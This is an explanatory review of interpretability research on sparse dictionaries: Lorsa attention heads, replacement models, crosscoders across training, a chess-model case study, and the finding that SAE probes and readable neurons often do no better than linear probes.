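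In April 2025, Zhengfu He and colleagues gathered more evidence of attention superposition in the Lorsa paper. Anthropic researchers had constructed a toy model that stores five known attention units in two heads, which proves that such superposition is possible. In real models, several heads often contribute to the same SAE feature, but this is limited evidence because it assumes the feature is a single thing. If the feature is a combination, like the Einstein feature that Leask and colleagues decomposed, different heads may supply different parts.

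Lorsa replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, each of which reads and writes along one direction. For head $h$, with a reading direction $w_v^h$ and a writing direction $w_o^h$, the activation on token $i$ is

$$z_i^h=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}^h\,(w_v^h\cdot x_j),$$

and the head adds $z_i^h w_o^h$ to the output. Only the K heads with the largest activations count on each token. The training loss is the squared difference between Lorsa's output and that of the original layer. Each term in the sum belongs to one earlier token, so one can see directly where a head gets its information. For Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has about 32,000 Lorsa heads, of which 128 are active per token, compared with 32 original heads. The replacement has 512 million parameters per layer, eight times as many as the attention layer it explains.

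The queries and keys that determine $A^h$ are as wide as in the original heads. Because they are so wide, Lorsa heads share them in groups of 128 in Llama and 64 in the small language model Pythia-160M. Such a group is almost an original attention head with a sparsity rule added, as the team acknowledges in the paper. Lorsa learns something new about where to attend, rather than only copying the model's attention patterns and sorting their outputs, but the gain is small. The unexplained variance was 11.2% when training could change the queries and keys, compared with 12.4% when the team locked them to the original weights.

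The team compared Lorsa heads with SAE features by having GPT-4o describe each one from examples and then predict its behaviour on other text. Across 24 comparisons in Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and lower in 3, and the other 15 were ties. This supports the paper's claim that the two are about equally interpretable. Scores for both fell in deeper layers.

According to the paper's main text, about 25% of Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads. The appendix gives a higher share for Pythia, based on how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of a Lorsa head's output. One is enough for about half the Lorsa heads, a quarter need two, and the rest need three or more, so about half are spread out by that definition. One example is an induction head that works only for the word "you", to which two of the model's own induction heads contribute almost equally.

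When Llama is given the prompt "36+62=", six Lorsa heads bring the two numbers to the final token, three for each. For the first number, one head responds to values from 27 to 43, another to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and another to last digits of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. For the second number, one head responds to values from 55 to 99, another to values from 38 to 63, and another to a last digit of 2, which leaves only 62. These heads identify the numbers but don't add them, so the explanation covers only part of the calculation.

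The heads also respond to different things in different operations. The head that responds to a second number ending in 2 in addition responds in subtraction when the smaller number ends in 2, and in multiplication when the second number is 2 or 12. Zhengfu He and colleagues say that each arithmetic head corresponds to an "atomic operation", but this one needs a different description for each type of arithmetic. In the 2026 conference version, they also report induction heads that work on characters rather than whole tokens.

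### Shared attention patterns and "dark matter"

Zhengfu He and his co-authors call the shared queries and keys a significant limitation, since they raise doubts about whether each head can be understood independently. Their early attempts also failed to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers, as the original induction heads do with heads that attend to the previous token. The current documentation, OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, still describes shared queries and keys and strongly recommends starting them from the original attention weights. Anthropic's researchers found attention difficult too. They began with an ambitious "Attention Replacement Layer" and then turned to narrower studies, according to an update on their Transformer Circuits Thread. One of their open questions was whether attention features need several dimensions in the queries and keys.

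Another open problem is that the dictionaries fail to explain part of the attention output. Lorsa and SAEs do badly on the same layers and tokens, and their errors point in related directions. Zhengfu He and colleagues suggest there may be "dark matter" that sparse dictionary learning in general can't capture, such as very rare features or structure that is non-linear or not sparse.

The matching error sizes alone are weak evidence, because both methods tend to make larger errors on tokens with larger attention outputs. The related error directions are better evidence that both methods miss some of the same content. But both methods assume that a few active directions make up each output, so their agreement can't show whether all dictionaries would miss this content or only dictionaries of this size and sparsity. Lorsa generally has the larger error, which the paper attributes to its task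 being harder, because an SAE receives the output it has to reconstruct, while Lorsa has to predict it.

### Complete Replacement Models

Sparse replacements for each kind of layer make it possible to trace a whole model. The Lorsa paper traced a two-layer transformer and recovered the circuit for induction, but found nothing more interesting involving transcoder features, which the authors attributed to the model's limited abilities. In February 2026, OpenMOSS combined Lorsa and transcoders into what it calls a Complete Replacement Model, introduced in the post *Bridging the Attention Gap*. That April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia users could generate their own circuit graphs with it.

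The project extends a method that Anthropic published in 2025 as *Circuit Tracing*. Anthropic's researchers replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers. For each prompt they drew an attribution graph, in which the nodes are tokens, active features and possible outputs, and the connections show how strongly each node affects the next. They held the model's own attention patterns fixed, so the graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended there. *Circuit Tracing* lists these missing attention circuits as a limitation.

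Complete Replacement Models add a node for each active Lorsa head. According to Neuronpedia, selecting one of these nodes shows which features, and which pairs of query and key features, contributed most to its attention. The Othello paper had already split attention scores into pairs of features. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic also explained attention patterns through interactions between features, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, and added the results to attribution graphs. The new element in February 2026 was therefore the sparse attention heads, which give the movement of information its own nodes.

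Those nodes add reconstruction error. Anthropic's original graphs use the model's own attention layers, which introduce none, whereas Lorsa adds its error to that of the transcoders. Attribution graphs represent such errors as nodes that nobody can inspect. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a November paper on improving cross-layer transcoders, measures their effect by the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that avoids error nodes. Over 100 prompts, its new design raised this share by 0.04 over a version that fixes the number of active features in each layer. Measuring the same share for Qwen3-1.7B, with and without Lorsa, would show whether explaining attention is worth the extra error. Neuronpedia's description of the graphs doesn't include this measurement.

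### Circuits made of neurons

A paper from January 2026 questions whether sparse circuits need learned features. It reports circuits of ordinary MLP neurons that are as sparse as circuits of SAE features and equally faithful to the model's behaviour. Two changes closed the gap between neurons and SAE features. The paper used the neurons themselves, before the output matrix mixes them, while earlier comparisons had used the numbers in the MLP layer's output. It also replaced integrated gradients, a common way of assigning credit that can be noisy in deep models, with a more accurate method, RelP.

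In making the case for transcoders, Ge and colleagues had argued that neurons offer no guarantee of sparse, informative connections to features. They acknowledged that a transcoder and an MLP layer have much the same structure, but said the key difference was that the transcoder's features are sparse and interpretable. If neuron circuits can be just as small, sparsity no longer separates the two. Constant connections don't separate them either, at least in a model like GPT-2, because the weights linking one neuron's output to another's input are as fixed as those between transcoder features. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, so a circuit made of them has no reconstruction error.

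The objection doesn't refute two of the claims made by Zhengfu He and his co-authors. The result concerns the size and accuracy of the circuits, not whether each neuron has one meaning, and a small, faithful circuit can still consist of parts that nobody can describe. The contrast between the two "Mary" prompts depends on being able to say what each feature represents. The result also concerns MLP layers, so it doesn't challenge attention superposition or the case for Lorsa. Attention heads have no equivalent of MLP neurons to use as units instead, and He and his co-authors found the heads themselves too coarse.

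## What the features have been used for, and whether simpler methods do as well

Zhengfu He and his co-authors mostly use features to describe models, whether by comparing two of them, following one through its training, or explaining a particular decision. The Llama Scope paper also mentions the possibility that features may help reduce hallucination and unsafe behaviour. A feature could describe a model well without helping to control it, so the two claims need separate evidence.

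### Comparing a transformer with Mamba

If SAE features reflect something general about language, different models should share them. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), which Zhengfu He co-authored, looked for shared features in the transformer Pythia-160M and a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba carries information forward in a running state that each token updates, rather than through attention layers, and uses a short convolution to mix each token with the few before it. The two models share a training dataset and a tokenizer.

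The team trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every block, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba. They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature $i$, they searched all the Mamba features for the one whose activations followed it most closely:

$$\rho_i=\max_j\,\mathrm{corr}\big(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\,v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big),$$

where each $v$ lists a feature's activations on the million tokens. The average was 0.74. The same search in a second Pythia, trained from a different random seed, gave 0.76, and a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia gave 0.81. So the average match with Mamba falls 0.26 short of a perfect 1, but 0.19 of that gap appears even when the model stays the same and only the SAE training differs. Individual neurons in the two models showed almost no similarity.

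The closest matches were mostly between simple features. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95, but Wang and colleagues found that features with correlations near 1 typically respond to a single token, such as a prefix or a punctuation mark. Two models that share a tokenizer would probably both have such features, whatever else they had learned. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because the two matched features responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. The search also slightly favoured Mamba, which has twice as many layers and so had about 590,000 candidates for each Pythia feature, compared with 295,000 in the second Pythia.

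The team then examined how Mamba performs induction, which means predicting token B when token A reappears after an earlier A-B pair. In a transformer, one head copies information about A to B's position, which lets an induction head find B later. By patching in values from altered texts, the team traced a similar process in Mamba to layer 17, where the convolution merges A and B and writes the pair into the running state. Mamba does this one token late, at the position after B, and the team doesn't know why. These experiments altered Mamba's own components rather than SAE features, so they support the claim that the models work similarly but add little to the case for SAEs.

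### Following features through training

Researchers who train a separate SAE on each saved version of a model have to work out which features correspond. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided this with a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that produces one list of feature activations for several snapshots of a model at once. Each snapshot $\theta$ has its own encoder and decoder:

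$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^{enc}_\theta a_\theta(x)+b^{enc}\Big),\qquad \hat a_\theta(x)=W^{dec}_\theta f(x)+b^{dec}_\theta.$$

Here $a_\theta(x)$ is the snapshot's activation on token $x$, and $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. The sparsity penalty depends on each feature's activation multiplied by the length of its decoder column in each snapshot. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct an early snapshot, training shrinks its column there to almost zero length. The team, which includes Zhengfu He, therefore uses the column's length to measure how far a feature has developed.

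That measure needs a check, because $f(x)$ combines all the snapshots and a feature could be active thanks to the later ones alone. The team used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p(x)=\mathrm{sigmoid}(w\cdot x+b).$$

A probe learns $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples. Here the label was whether a crosscoder feature was active, and each probe used only one snapshot's activations. Probe errors were smaller for longer columns (average correlation −0.87), so the measure seems sound.

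The main experiments covered 32 snapshots each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from their random starting weights to step 143,000. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed from the start, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction heads depend on previous-token heads. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 across 100 features, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

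Before step 1,000, the model's loss falls quickly though few features are forming. Ge and colleagues found that the model's predictions in this period come to match how often each token occurs and how often it follows a given token. They propose that the model learns these simple statistics before it forms features.

They also connected features to a grammar task, using sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with an earlier noun. Features for plural nouns emerged before features that mark the end of the phrase between the noun and the verb. Removing a few tens of features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few tens recovered it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a separate study from the same month, also describes features that develop from detectors of particular tokens into more abstract categories.

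### Explaining a chess move

The most direct evidence that features affect a model's decisions comes from the chess study by Lin and colleagues. They studied BT4, a version of Leela Chess Zero. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats the 64 squares as tokens. Without searching through future moves, it solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles. The team decomposed each MLP layer into 16,384 transcoder features and each attention layer into the same number of Lorsa features, with 30 active per square.

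In a blind comparison, three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature or neuron responded to one thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and MLP neurons 2.05. The team also wrote rules for selected features and tested them on board positions. A feature that detects the opponent's knight matched its rule perfectly. For a feature that detects mating threats by the opponent's queen, 67% of the squares where it was active fitted the rule, but it was active on only 10% of the squares that fitted the rule. The team suspects that such features are narrower than the rules written for them.

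In the main case study, White can give checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, which a bishop on d3 supports. The model gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, below a pawn capture on g7 at 35.8%. Lin and colleagues changed individual features to find out why:

| Intervention | Move | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block attention from d3 to h7 in three bishop features | Queen takes h7 | 28.75% | 23.35% |
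| Reverse those three features | Queen takes h7 | 28.75% | 0.7% |
| Mark h7 as defended by Black's rook | Queen takes h7 | 28.75% | 9.32% |
| Remove the feature for White's pawn on g2 | Queen takes h7 | 28.8% | 90.6% |
| Mark g7 as exposed to a rook or queen threat | Pawn takes g7 | 35.78% | 32.58% |

Removing the pawn feature had almost the same effect as taking the pawn off the board, which raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. That is strong evidence that the feature carries information about the pawn to later layers, but it doesn't explain why the pawn matters so much. The team attributes this to the model overestimating defensive considerations, including threats to g7 and whether the pawn protects the queen. However, changing the features for these considerations moved the probabilities by only a few percent. The collapse to 0.7% is also less impressive than it looks,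 because the intervention subtracted twice each feature's contribution, which reversed the bishop's support instead of just removing it.

Across many positions, the team compared the 100 most influential features for the model's two preferred moves. The average overlap was 7%, or about 13 shared features, and it fell to 1.6% when the model strongly preferred one move. They conclude that the model considers moves in parallel. The low overlap may be partly because different moves involve different squares, since it rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

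### Linear probes on practical tasks

None of these three studies tests whether features help anyone detect or prevent bad behaviour. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested detection on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained linear probes and other standard classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and compared them with SAE probes, which choose the 16 or 128 features whose activations differ most between the two answers and learn a weight for each. If features are real concepts, they should help most when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable.

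To keep the comparison fair, the researchers imagined a practitioner who chooses the method that works best on validation data and then applies it to new data. With plentiful, balanced examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having SAE probes available slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also didn't meaningfully improve results with as few as two training examples or with classes as uneven as 95 to 5. In a direct comparison, they didn't improve on linear probes when up to half the training labels were random.

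SAE probes also often did worse on unfamiliar data. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. A feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use every token in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched from the last token to each feature's highest activation over all tokens, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they added a probe that learns how much weight to give each token to the competing methods. They also compared eight SAE designs, including the Top-K design behind Llama Scope, and found no statistically significant improvement in newer designs over older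 ones. They report replicating their core results on Llama-3.1-8B with the Llama Scope SAEs.

In a more favourable result, a single SAE feature active on ungrammatical text helped the researchers find mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset. A linear probe could also find such errors, but the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 for detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which the team found very effective and needed little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being. The two studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda contributed to both.

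Together, these studies cast doubt on whether current SAEs will improve detection of unsafe behaviour when labelled examples are available. They don't test whether changing features can reduce hallucination or unsafe behaviour, so that part of Llama Scope's suggestion remains unproven but not refuted. They also don't test whether SAEs can find concepts nobody expected, which linear probes can't do because they need labels. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the 113-task study, the researchers called SAEs exciting but wrote that there was "not yet much evidence that they are useful in their current form".

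### Untrained models and different seeds

A more basic doubt is whether the features belong to the model or come from the text and the SAE's training. The crosscoder study by Ge and colleagues found features at step 0, when Pythia's weights were still random, and cites two earlier papers that also found features in random networks. One likely reason is that even a random network gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word without the network having learned anything about it. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features existed from the start, which the team links to how common single-token features are in early layers.

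A readable feature is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a concept. This makes Llama Scope's interpretability scores less convincing, since they came only from SAEs on a trained model. It also makes the near-perfect matches between Pythia and Mamba less informative, since many of them involve single tokens. The criticism applies much less to the features that form around step 1,000, or to the chess features that change the model's move when removed. The closest thing to a response from Zhengfu He is the crosscoder paper's discussion of features at step 0. There is no known direct reply from him to this criticism, the probing results or the recent work on neurons.

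*Learning to Read Out* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained with different random seeds learn partly different features. The average match of 0.81 in the Mamba study also suggests this. This is a problem because an SAE that discovers a model's own parts should find the same ones when retrained on the same activations with a different seed. Wang and colleagues themselves wrote that SAEs could serve their purpose only if SAE training added little randomness. A crosscoder removes the need to match features between snapshots, but another crosscoder with a different seed might still find a different set.

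This counts against the Othello paper's claim that dictionaries find a model's fundamental features, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that each dictionary provides one useful description among several. In another test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. How much this matters for language models depends on how closely the synthetic data resemble real activations. Wang and colleagues had acknowledged in 2024 that SAEs find only a subset of a model's true features, if such features exist, and may find combinations of them instead.

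### Readable neurons

In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether dictionaries were necessary. SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the classic evidence for this. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, were easy to interpret, but Cammarata finds that 99% to 100% are after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. He also argues that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, but he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

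In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported a test on one language model that kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that the model had selected for a token. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended this test to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same loss limit fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the number needed per token increased about twentyfold. A single prediction can therefore depend on a very large number of neurons, even if each one is readable.

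In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic considered what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to inputs as different as the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the token "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This leaves open whether the same neuron adds one concept in some texts and a different one in others.

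These findings weaken the argument Zhengfu He and his co-authors used to motivate dictionaries, that MLP neurons are too muddled to study. They also support the circuit result in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The low scores for neurons in the chess study are evidence on the other side, but the players judged neurons by where they were active, not by what they contributed. A neuron like the one for "John" would do badly on that test.

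The residual stream could still have superposition even if every MLP neuron represented a single, readable feature. An MLP layer usually has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output directions could not all be orthogonal.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons, too, usually detect harmful text less well than linear probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they generally do better than keyword search. Neurons were more useful for changing a model's behaviour, where they worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Since neurons require no additional training, they are a simple baseline for SAEs to beat on both of these tasks.
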